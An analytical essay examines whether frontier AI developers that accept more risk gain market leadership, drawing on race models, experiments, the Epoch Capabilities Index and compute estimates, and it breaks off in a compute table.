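# Does AI market leadership reward risk acceptance, or resources and talent?

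## What it means to say that the least cautious developer wins

A small number of companies build the most capable general-purpose AI models, which write text and computer code, answer questions and increasingly carry out long tasks on their own. The best known are Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google (through Google DeepMind), Meta, Moonshot, OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai. A *frontier developer* is a company whose best models are at or near the highest general capability available. These companies compete for customers, investors, researchers and computer chips, and each decides how many precautions to take. A precaution is any step that lowers the chance of harm, such as testing a model before release, limiting what users can do with it, protecting it from theft or pausing its training. Precautions may take time, reduce sales or use computing power ("compute").

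Many people conclude from that cost that the market favours *risk acceptance*, the willingness to skip or weaken precautions in order to gain speed or sales. In its strongest form the argument runs like this:

1. Precautions slow a developer down.
2. Speed compounds. Better models bring in revenue and investment, which pay for the compute and the researchers behind the next model.
3. The harm from a skipped precaution mostly falls on outsiders or arrives late, so customers and investors do not punish it.
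4. At least one developer will accept more risk than the rest.
5. That developer therefore pulls ahead, and the others either shrink or copy it.

Few writers commit to all five steps. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a synthesis of research with contributions from over 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) make the milder claim that firms that invest heavily in reducing risk "may face competitive disadvantages" against firms that put speed first. They add that a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to "less-cautious competitors". They explain this as a market failure, in which the company sells the product and other people bear part of its cost. The works they cite are mostly formal models of races and analyses of incentives, which reasonably support claims about what companies are tempted to do but provide little evidence of what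 has happened to cautious companies.

People inside the industry accept part of the argument too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, warned that a commercial "race to the bottom" can make the risks of AI more acute. Karpf (2026), a critic of Amodei, agrees with that warning in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* and goes further, calling a race for market share and investor cash among a few unregulated companies a recipe for the worst outcomes. But Karpf also thinks that Anthropic is winning this race, and by Amodei's account Anthropic has tried to put caution ahead of speed. Karpf's complaint holds even if the winner is not the most reckless company, so he cannot be making quite the same claim as the five steps above.

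### Three different claims

The *leadership claim* is the literal reading, that the least cautious developer ends up in front. Amodei describes the aim of Anthropic's founding strategy as showing that a company can build carefully and still succeed commercially, so that companies start to compete on safety. If the leadership claim is true, this strategy has to fail, because a careful company will either abandon its precautions or fall behind.

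The *pace claim* is that the least cautious developer sets the pace for everyone, even if it never leads the market. Suppose a company in fourth place releases each model after one week of testing. The leader had planned to test for two months, but cuts that to three weeks after seeing customers try the new model. The fourth-place company is still fourth, but the industry as a whole now tests less.

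ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* disputes the common argument that American companies cannot slow down because Chinese ones would carry on and overtake them. It puts Chinese developers about 6 to 7 months behind, and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind without "drafting", which means training on the outputs of American models, reusing efficiency gains that American companies have already proven, and buying similar training material for less. If that is right, much of the Chinese companies' speed comes from American progress, and an American slowdown would slow them too. This is one analyst's estimate, though, and it does not refute the pace claim, since American companies may still rush for fear of being overtaken, even if that could never happen.

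The *competition claim* is that rivalry loosens everyone's precautions, whoever leads. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists race dynamics among the "risk amplifiers" that push companies to deploy systems before testing them adequately. The economists Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn reach a similar result in a mathematical model of firms racing to build human-level AI. According to UChicago Harris' *New Research Finds Competition Can Make the Race for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), each firm in the model spends a larger share of its resources on speed as more firms enter. The number of firms matters much more here than the character of any one of them. The result depends on a very large prize for being first. As *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* points out, cutting safety benefits a firm only when it raises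 the chance of winning by enough.

Either claim can be true without the other. An industry in which every company tests less each year, but the most careful one always leads, would fit the competition claim and refute the leadership claim. It is also possible for every company to test more than it did last year while the one that tests least leads. When a company weakens a safety commitment and cites its rivals as the reason, that is some evidence of competitive pressure, but not evidence that the weakening helped the company lead.

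### Selection and imitation

The phrase "the market selects for recklessness" borrows the idea of selection from biology. In an industry, selection means that the mix of companies changes because one kind grows or survives more than another. For selection to favour risk acceptance, developers must differ in caution, those differences must last, and being less cautious must make a developer grow faster.

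Suppose, for example, that two developers start with equal revenue. One triples its revenue every year, while the other loses time to testing and grows two and a half times a year. After three years the first has 27 times its starting revenue and the second about 16 times, so the faster company has 63% of their combined sales. The typical dollar now goes to a less careful company, although neither company has changed its behaviour. But this shift is slow, and the careful company still has more than a third of the market after three years. In an industry of nine or so companies, one good research idea or a rich parent company could easily outweigh an effect of that size.

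Each condition is open to doubt, though the first is the easiest to grant. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that a model's danger depends on which safeguards its developer adds, how the developer tests them, and whether it will hold the model back when something looks wrong. It is less clear whether these differences between developers last. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, documents that set out how a company plans to manage the risks of more capable models. Companies with similar documents can still behave very differently, but if their practices converge as the documents have, the market will have few differences to select on. Caution might even increase growth if customers will pay for a model that makes fewer mistakes, in which case the market would select for careful developers.

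Imitation is a change in what existing companies do because they copy or respond to a rival. It can happen within weeks, without any company shrinking, and it can make companies either more or less cautious. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the newsletter writer Zvi quotes an example from Amodei. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few such messages, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice.

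Amodei is hardly a neutral source, and Zvi suspects that some candidates praise a practice because they want the job. Zvi's larger objection is that Anthropic, by racing towards more powerful AI to set an example, also induces rivals to race. If he is right, a company that rivals imitate can increase the industry's precautions while shortening the time available for them.

### Leading in capability, in the market and in pace

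"Leading" also has several meanings. *Capability leadership* means having the most capable model at a given date, as measured by a broad index or set of tests. *Market leadership* means having the largest revenue, customer base or valuation. *Pace-setting* means making decisions that cause other companies to speed up or slow down.

There is no reason to expect all of these to have the same cause. A company gets the most capable model through compute, researchers, methods and data, and perhaps by saving time on precautions. Revenue also depends on price, sales staff, customers' trust in the product, and whether it is already built into software they use. Setting the pace depends on what rivals believe and fear, and a company can do it with a cheap model and hardly any revenue.

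In November 2026, the different senses of winning were only loosely connected. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion on November 19 in the largest initial public offering ever, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. That valuation is a kind of market leadership, though it reflects investors' expectations of future profits. OpenAI and Anthropic were closer in capability. According to Zvi in *AI #195*, OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on one widely used index and trailed it by three points on another. Neither the valuation nor the scores show which company the others were hurrying to keep up with.

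### How the Epoch Capabilities Index measures a lead

The two models tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI. AI researchers usually measure models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks. Epoch AI notes that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. By then the best models all score near the top, so their scores no longer show which is better. Epoch AI's *Overview* explains that the ECI avoids this problem by combining 41 benchmarks into one scale. When several models have taken the same two tests, their scores show which test is harder. Chains of these comparisons link an old model to a new one even if the two have no test in common.

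The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that measures how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. WeirdML and ARC-AGI, for example, both have a difficulty of about 145. As a model's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, which has the steeper slope. Epoch fixes the scale by placing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. The units are a convention, so an ECI of 160 does not mean "twice as capable" as an ECI of 80.

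Points are more useful when converted into time. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. For models without that ability, the rate was 6 points a year. Epoch AI has also estimated a rate of about 15 points a year since April 2024, up from about 8 before. At 14 or 15 points a year, one point is worth a little under four weeks. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, scored 157.3. Epoch's trend line for the frontier passed that level in early February, so Kimi K3 was about five months behind it.

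That figure is backward-looking. A *lead* is the time a follower would need to reach the leader's present capability, and the two numbers are equal only if the follower keeps advancing at the frontier's speed. ChinaTalk's estimate that the gap would double without drafting is a reason to be careful about treating them as equal.

Leads at the top are short. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 held first place for about a year after March 2023, and that the next longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. Between September 2024 and June 2026, first place changed hands five times among OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and Google DeepMind once held it for 16 days. The companies' attitudes to risk probably didn't change that often. Caution might affect how often a company reaches the top, but it cannot explain most individual changes.

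The ECI has two weaknesses for this question. First, its scores are noisy. In June 2026 Claude Fable 5 took first place with 162.5 points against 161.7 for GPT-5.5 Pro, a gap equal to about three weeks of progress, but Epoch's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 alone is more than six points wide, or over five months. Second, the index dates models by their release, and Bengio and colleagues point out that leading companies have more capable systems in-house than the ones they sell. A developer that finishes a model first and then tests it for two months will appear two months less advanced than it is, so the index can't distinguish careful testing from slow research.

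### What evidence would count

Evidence that the least cautious developer wins would require a measure of each developer's caution taken before the outcome, and a finding that the less cautious ones gained ground on rivals with similar compute, money and staff. It is difficult to agree on such a measure. Amodei says that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or part of its lead to stay true to its mission. The day before the company's share sale, a public statement with more than 1,000 signatories, including Nobel laureates, drew attention to its risk-taking. (The Center for AI Safety led the statement and publishes the newsletter in which Hiscott and Hendrycks describe it.) Anthropic's success counts for or against the claim depending on which description of the company a reader accepts.

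A developer that slows down and keeps its position would count against the leadership claim, and a recent delay at Anthropic is a small test of this. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that eleven days after the share sale, the company postponed the first and most expensive stage of training its next flagship model by at least six weeks to strengthen safeguards. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that smaller research runs would continue. At the frontier's usual rate of progress, six weeks corresponds to about 1.6 ECI points, which is well within the index's margin of error. But some companies have held first place for far less than six weeks, so Anthropic could lose the top spot on a given date without being measurably worse off a year later. OpenAI's and Google's schedules during those weeks bear on the separate question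 of whether a leading company can set a slower pace.

Good evidence for the pace claim would be a leader that shortened its testing after a less careful rival's release, preferably with documents or staff accounts that explain why. A leader that kept to its schedule through several such releases would count against it. If the competition claim is right, precautions should weaken across the industry as more developers arrive or as leads shrink. The spread of safety frameworks is only weak evidence against that, since Bengio and colleagues find little evidence so far on whether the voluntary measures that leading developers share work in the long term.

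A short track record also makes risk-taking look safer than it is. Some of the harms are *tail risks*, very large and rare harms that ordinary customers seldom see coming. A company that accepts a 2% chance of disaster every year has about a 92% chance of getting through four years without one, and until a disaster happens, its results will suggest that skipping precautions did no harm.

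## How race models weigh capability against risk-taking

Because there are only a few years of evidence, the belief that recklessness wins rests heavily on mathematical models of races. In these models, several teams compete to finish a powerful AI system, and a team can go faster by taking fewer precautions. A team's result depends on its ability and resources as well as the risks it takes, so the models can show when one outweighs the other.

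### A race in which safety costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, set out a model that later papers regularly cite. In it, n teams compete to build the first advanced AI. Each has a capability c, which chance places anywhere between 0 and a maximum μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Its score is

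score = c − s

and the team with the highest score wins. A full set of precautions therefore costs one point of score, however capable the team is. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a successful AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. For companies, e = 1 would describe a market that leaves nothing for the runner-up.

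The paper looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team would gain by changing its own choice alone. The answer depends on what the teams know. Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. In the symmetric equilibrium all teams choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to it and a rival's win is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se and the expected gain is ε × se/μ. But the team is now ε more likely to cause a disaster in the races it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

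s = μ/(en)

or at s = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. With two teams and e = 1, a μ of 0.5 gives a safety level of 0.25 and a 75% chance of disaster. Once μ reaches 2, both teams take every precaution.

Now suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability, and let Δ be the gap between the best team and the second best. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by going below s − Δ, so overtaking is worth slightly less than s − Δ. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The second team therefore stays put as long as s − Δ is no more than s(1 − e), which rearranges to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing first place, so it chooses

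s = Δ/e

again with a ceiling of 1. A leader with a large gap behind it takes every precaution, while a leader with a small gap gives most of them up.

If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, they all take the same precautions and the most capable one wins. If each team knows only its own capability, more capable teams choose more safety (s = c/(en − e + 1), up to 1) and the most capable one still wins, so the winner is at least as careful as any other team. This is close to the opposite of the claim that AI market leadership rewards risk acceptance.

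The model supports the pace claim much better. When enmity (e) is 1, the second team gets nothing from the leader's success, so it would drop every precaution for any chance of winning. It still loses, but the threat limits the leader's precautions to exactly the size of its lead. With two teams and public information, the chance of disaster is then 83% at μ = 0.5, 42% at μ = 2 and 23% at μ = 4. With five teams, it is 67% at μ = 2. Halving e reduces the risk as much as doubling μ, because the two affect it only through their ratio.

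The race is safer when teams know less about their own and each other's capabilities. At μ = 4, the chance of disaster is 8% if each team knows only its own capability, and zero if no team knows even that. AI companies are much closer to the public case, where teams know each other's capabilities, since they test each other's models within days of release.

### When one team is more careful than the other

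All the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model want the same things and differ only in capability. The model is therefore a poor test of the leadership claim, which is about developers with different attitudes to risk. Armstrong and colleagues do not analyse a race between such developers, but their scoring rule is enough to calculate the result.

Take two teams, one of which always chooses s = 0 and the other always s = 1. The careful team wins only if its capability is more than one point higher. Picture a square with one team's capability along each side, from 0 to μ. The careful team wins inside a triangle in one corner, with two sides of length μ − 1 and an area of (μ − 1)²/2, out of a total area of μ². So for μ of at least 1, the reckless team wins with probability

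1 − (μ − 1)²/(2μ²)

The same reasoning applies to one reckless team against eight careful ones, about the number of companies at the frontier today. The reckless team is certain to win if its capability is within one point of the maximum. Otherwise, it wins only if no rival is ahead of it by one point or more.

| Spread in capability (μ) | Reckless team beats one careful rival | Recklessness changes the winner (two teams) | Reckless team beats eight careful rivals |
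|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 2 | 87.5% | 37.5% | 61% |
| 4 | 72% | 22% | 36% |
| 10 | 60% | 9.5% | 21% |

The advantage of recklessness depends on how much time skipping precautions saves, relative to the spread in capability. Suppose a full set of precautions takes two months. If differences in compute, staff and methods put developers up to two months apart, the ratio of spread to time saved, μ, is 1, and a team that skips every precaution always beats rivals that take them all. If those differences put developers up to 20 months apart, μ is 10, and the reckless team beats one such rival 60% of the time. It would have won half the races anyway, so most of its wins don't depend on recklessness.

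A team that takes half the precautions gives up half a point, so it has the same chance of winning as a fully careful team in a race where capability is spread twice as widely.

With nine teams, the reckless one is always the most likely winner, because its chance of winning is above the 11% that an equal share would give it. But at μ = 4 it still loses almost two races in three. An observer looking at such an industry on a random date would therefore probably find a careful company in front, even though recklessness helps.

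Even when resources matter far more than risk-taking, risk-taking decides close races. Between two teams less than one point apart, the reckless one wins every time. This matters at the top of the AI industry, where leads usually last weeks or a few months. The spread between the three leading companies may be small compared with the time that precautions take, while the spread across all nine is large. If so, recklessness could affect which of the three leads without helping the eighth-place company join them.

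The calculation understates the value of lasting advantages because every race starts with a new draw of luck, whereas a real company with twice its rival's compute will probably still have more compute next year. If a careful company has a lasting advantage worth three months, a rival that saves two months by skipping tests will repeatedly lose to it. The calculation also shows only who finishes first. In the original model, a win with s = 0 always ends in disaster, so no team would want it. Real developers skip some precautions and usually avoid disaster, so the temptation to take risks is stronger than the extreme case suggests.

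### What a head start is worth

In Armstrong's model, a team that is even slightly ahead wins everything, but in most markets customers can switch to a product that arrives later, and several companies can make money at once. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies *race decisiveness*, which is how strongly a small head start raises the chance of winning the commercial prize.

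Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models three developers during a "takeoff", the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses how much of its compute to spend on research that makes its models more capable. A catastrophe at any of them destroys the value of all three. If they all survive, one wins a prize, and each also keeps a fixed stake of its own. If developer i finishes the takeoff after Tᵢ months, its chance of winning the prize is

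pᵢ = e^(−κTᵢ) / (sum of e^(−κT) over all developers)

In what economists call a logit contest, each month of head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by e^κ, where κ (kappa) is the decisiveness of the race per month. At κ = 0 the prize is a lottery in which speed doesn't matter, and at very large κ the first to arrive almost certainly wins.

With Gan's main value of κ = 0.075, finishing one month earlier multiplies a developer's odds of winning by 1.08, and finishing twelve months earlier multiplies them by e^0.9, or about 2.5. If a developer finishes a year before two tied rivals, it wins the prize 55% of the time, compared with 33% if all three tie.

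Few precautions take a year, so a two-month gain is a more useful example. By the same formula, finishing two months sooner multiplies a developer's odds of winning by 1.16 and raises its chance from 33.3% to 36.7%. In Gan's baseline the prize makes up half of the industry's total value, so those 3.4 percentage points are worth about 5% of the developer's expected earnings. A company might well skip a test for that much, but skipping it will seldom decide who wins. Anthropic's six-week postponement would lower its chance from 33% to 31% if its two rivals carried on as before. A developer that halved its capability research would finish about four months later, which would lower its chance to 27%.

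These figures depend on κ, the reward for speed, which nobody has measured. Gan infers κ from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. In that scenario, a full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months and ends in catastrophe 75% of the time. Gan then assumes that racing developers spend 50% of their compute on capability research and works out how large κ must be for that choice to make sense.

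Gan calculates κ by balancing a developer's gain from speeding up by one month against the added danger. If all three developers sped up by a month, the cumulative hazard (the monthly risks of catastrophe added together) would rise by 8.3 percentage points. One developer speeding up alone adds a third of that, about 2.75 points, so a developer that still chooses to spend 50% must gain about 2.75% from the extra month. At an interest rate of 3% a year, getting its money sooner accounts for only 0.25%. Gan attributes the other 2.5% to the prize, which gives κ = 0.075.

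Because κ is inferred from the other assumptions, it changes a great deal when they do. Gan assumes that the prize makes up half of the industry's value. If it made up a quarter, the same fit would need κ = 0.15, and a year's head start would multiply the odds by six. When Gan uses a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, κ is only about 0.01, and a year's head start multiplies the odds by about 1.1. If the chance of catastrophe is below roughly 12%, no value of κ fits.

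The more dangerous a race is, the larger the reward must be to explain why sensible people are running it. But a developer might race because it thinks the danger is small, or because its founders want to be first. Fitting κ to its speed would then overstate how decisive the market is. Gan acknowledges this and describes the numbers as an illustrative scenario rather than estimates. Halving κ would lead the developers in the model to spend 8% of their compute on capability research, while doubling it would lead them to spend 95%, the most the model allows.

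### Long races and crowded ones

Armstrong's teams race once for a single prize. AI companies also sell products along the way, and *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) shows that income from those sales can reverse the result. In its game, two players develop a technology over several rounds. In each round a player chooses SAFE, which moves it one step at a small cost, or UNSAFE, which moves it 1.5 steps in the main example at no cost. The players share a small income in every round, and the first to finish gets a large prize. A player that always chooses UNSAFE loses everything with probability p. A simulated population of 100 players repeats the game, and players tend to copy whichever strategy earns more.

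In a short race, nearly all of a player's payoff comes from the final prize. Two SAFE players split the prize, as do two UNSAFE players, but the UNSAFE pair finishes sooner, so each earns 1.5 times as much per round. Each UNSAFE player also has a probability p of losing those earnings, so the UNSAFE pair is better off than the SAFE pair when 1.5 × (1 − p) is more than 1, which means p is below about 33%.

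Each player chooses separately, and an UNSAFE player that meets a SAFE one takes the whole prize. Against an opponent equally likely to be SAFE or UNSAFE, UNSAFE has the higher expected payoff until the risk reaches 78%. When the risk is between 33% and 78%, all the players would do better if everyone were SAFE, but UNSAFE spreads because players copy those who are more successful.

In a long race, the income from each round outweighs the distant prize. At a 60% risk of losing everything, UNSAFE players take over in a short race, but in a long race SAFE players take over, as do players that start with SAFE and then copy their opponent's last move. Monitoring also matters more in a long race, because a player caught being UNSAFE loses that round's income.

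The frontier AI industry resembles both a long competition for customers and a race for a decisive prize. The leading companies already earn tens of billions of dollars a year, as in a long competition, but some of their leaders and investors expect a decisive prize for reaching human-level AI first. A company that expects that prize has much more reason to cut corners than one that expects to compete for customers for the next twenty years, even if both have the same attitude to risk.

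The game cannot test the leadership claim, though, because all its players are equally capable (in Armstrong's terms, μ is zero). An UNSAFE player always beats a SAFE one unless a disaster occurs.

The competition claim has more support from the models. Han and colleagues find that UNSAFE wrongly spreads over a wider range of risks when there are more players, because it takes only one UNSAFE player to win the race. In Gan's model, two developers spend 11% of their compute on capability research, three spend 50% and four spend 95%. That calculation assumes that the industry's total danger at a given speed doesn't depend on the number of developers. If each developer instead adds its own fixed amount of danger, individual developers may slow down as others join, but total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates.

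Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) also find a critical number of firms in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, the full paper behind the University of Chicago result on competition. Below that number, a firm can expect to gain from building AGI (artificial general intelligence, their term for the prize). Above it, building AGI has negative expected value but firms still race, presumably because a firm that drops out would still suffer from a rival's disaster.

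Their result on resources matters more for the question of who leads. If every firm has more resources, AGI always arrives sooner. But whether the extra resources raise or lower the chance of disaster depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. Leading through resources is therefore not necessarily a safe alternative to leading through recklessness.

### How leaders and laggards behave

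A developer's position in the race may change how much risk it takes. In the two-firm model of *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a safety threshold rises over time, and racing below it carries no risk. Under the cooperative strategy, two level firms race up to the threshold and then advance along with it. If one firm is behind, it races at full speed until it catches up. An outsider who saw only the trailing firm's speed might call it reckless, though both firms are following the same strategy.

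In Gan's model, one developer's restraint slows its rivals and lowers the risk, but most of the benefit depends on the others joining in. When one developer cuts its capability research almost to nothing, its two rivals reduce theirs from 50% of compute to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. If all three made the same cut, the chance would fall to 6%.

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the experiment, and paired them as rival companies. The game resembled the one by Han and colleagues, with the same step sizes for Safe and Unsafe. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Fernández Domingos and Han place their study alongside several formal models of international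 technology races, including one by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe in which uncertainty and rivalry can tempt states to deploy risky technology.

The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units of play money, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. The winner could then lose all their earnings. The probability of this loss rose with their share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

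From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time in the 10% group and about 56% of the time in the 60% and 90% groups. The researchers had predicted in advance that players facing the 90% maximum would be more careful than those facing 60%, but they found no difference. The study's other main hypothesis was that players' taste for gambling, measured with a separate task, would predict who chose Unsafe, and it did not.

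The prize structure may explain much of this, because it gave players a strong incentive to be slightly less careful than their rivals. Two players who both chose Safe for nine rounds, the expected length of a race, would earn 59 units each. If one of them switched to Unsafe in a single round, that player would finish half a step ahead and take the whole prize. Even in the riskiest group, the switch would raise that player's expected earnings to about 99 units. Two players who both chose Unsafe throughout would average only 7 units.

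The finding in the paper's title, that falling behind drives people to choose Unsafe, has weaker support than the title suggests. It comes from an analysis the researchers had not planned in advance. When both players had just chosen Safe, players who were ahead were less likely to choose Unsafe in one version of the full statistical model (p = 0.048, just under the usual cut-off of 0.05), but the effect was not significant in another version (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, those further ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

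The opponent's behaviour was a much better predictor. In the full model, after both players had been Safe, an Unsafe choice by the opponent was associated with about 1.8 times higher odds that the player would choose Unsafe in the next round. This looks like imitation, but the researchers caution that the association may not be causal.

The experiment also cannot test whether risk-takers win, because its rules guarantee that they do. All players are equally capable and choosing Unsafe is faster, so whoever chooses it more often finishes ahead. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Humans Are More Diverse* that winners chose Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers, a gap that results from these rules.

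Pham and colleagues, who include both researchers from the first experiment, had language models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 33%, and Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite 83%, compared with 56% for people. A sentence in the prompt describing the player as more or less willing to take risks moved the rate by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model, so these rates shouldn't be read as the companies' own attitudes to risk.

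The effect of falling behind also varied. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when leading and 33% when last. When the prompt included a risk-seeking description, it chose Unsafe more often when leading (63%) than when last (50%). The researchers suspect the order reversed because players who had already chosen Unsafe were more likely to be in front. The same problem would affect any study of real companies that compared the leader's current behaviour with everyone else's.

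It is also doubtful that the models were reasoning about the race. In the researchers' tests, one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. The researchers call all their findings exploratory.

### What the models leave out

In all of these models, precautions that slow a developer down do nothing to attract customers, so the models leave out the possibility, raised earlier, that caution increases sales. If precautions raised a team's score in Armstrong's model, every team would take all of them, whatever its enmity and however small its lead, and there would be no trade-off between safety and speed. The models therefore describe what happens if precautions put a developer at a competitive disadvantage, but they cannot be used to determine whether precautions do so.

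These models also leave out the second step of the popular argument, that moving faster early helps a developer move faster later. Armstrong models a single race. In Gan's model, compute grows at the same rate whatever a developer does, and the payoff ignores revenue from customers during the race. Players in Han and colleagues' model race over many rounds, but an early lead doesn't make them faster later. A real company that releases two months early might use the extra revenue to buy chips and widen its lead. It might also lose that lead within weeks, as most leaders on the Epoch index have. No version of these models can show which is more common, because each assumes an answer.

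To measure race decisiveness, researchers would need to find releases that came early or late for reasons unrelated to the model's quality, such as a chip shortage, and track each company's revenue over the next year or two. Such cases are rare in an industry with about nine leading companies, and the results would still depend on how soon each rival released something better.

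## What compute and capital explain about who leads

The race models give each team its capability at the start, but real developers have to pay for much of theirs. Compute was Anthropic's largest operating expense in the second quarter of 2026, at $5.6 billion, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity*. If compute decides who has the best model, the company that can raise the most money will lead, and a company's attitude to risk matters only if it helps the company raise money.

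### How compute becomes a better model

A developer uses compute for four things. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next word across a very large amount of text. In post-training, the developer teaches it to be useful, increasingly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Researchers also run experiments to find out which ideas are worth testing in a large training run. Finally, the developer runs the finished model for customers, which is called serving or inference. Serving brings in money but does not by itself improve the model.

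Pre-training got most of the attention for years because of *scaling laws*. Around 2020, researchers at OpenAI found that a language model's prediction error falls along a smooth curve as its developer adds compute:

error = k × C^(−a)

Here C is the compute used in training, and k and a are constants that the researchers measure. Every tenfold increase in compute cuts the error by the same percentage, so each further cut takes ten times as much compute as the last. Doubling compute brings about 30% of the benefit of a tenfold increase. On this curve, a developer needs far more compute than its rivals to build a clearly better model.

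OpenAI used roughly 100 times more training compute for each new generation of GPT. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of the industry's leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that OpenAI broke the pattern with GPT-5, probably training it with less compute than its predecessor. Until 2024, developers typically spent about 100 times more on pre-training than on post-training. The reasoning techniques that appeared in September 2024 made post-training so productive that a developer could cut pre-training roughly tenfold and get the same performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer could match a model that took $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training by using the new techniques with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training.

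OpenAI could in principle have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI decided against it because it would have taken more experiments, data and time, while Anthropic's models were already beating OpenAI's at coding. Competition therefore pushed OpenAI to release a smaller model sooner. OpenAI saved time by giving up scale, and nothing in Epoch AI's account suggests that it also cut safety testing, so competition may have sped up the release without leading the company to accept more risk.

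Increasing pre-training compute still improved models. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow used Meta's eight text-only Llama 3 models of 2024 to estimate how performance rises with pre-training compute. GPT-4.5, with about ten times the pre-training compute of GPT-4, performed as well as that trend predicted, or slightly better, but it was a commercial disappointment. In *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI's Josh You told Transformer he believes OpenAI judged it worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller Anthropic model.

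Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to need more training compute than GPT-4.5. Outsiders cannot check this, because there appear to be no public estimates of training compute for the closed frontier models of 2026. In July 2026, the largest training run Epoch AI knew of was still xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (floating-point operations, the individual calculations a chip performs).

A developer's whole stock of compute is a better guide to what it can build than the size of any single training run, which leaves out the experiments behind a model. Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to final training runs or serving customers. It estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 may well have cost more to develop than GPT-4.5 even though its final run was smaller.

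### Compute beside capability

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing power available to five developers at the end of 2025, counting research, training and serving together. It measures this in H100 equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) shows that the compute estimates vary in quality. OpenAI disclosed its own capacity, 1.9 gigawatts of electrical power. Anthropic's estimate starts from 1.4 gigawatts, a figure that its competitor OpenAI gave investors. For Google DeepMind and Meta, Epoch AI had to guess how the parent company divides its chips between frontier AI and everything else.

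OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. If a developer has a fraction f of OpenAI's compute, it is therefore about

12 × ln(1/f) / ln 4

months behind. The table sets that lag beside each developer's record on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (millions of H100 equivalents, 90% range) | Months behind OpenAI in compute | Held first place on the ECI, September 2024 to June 2026 |
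|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | 0 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | 1 | Yes |
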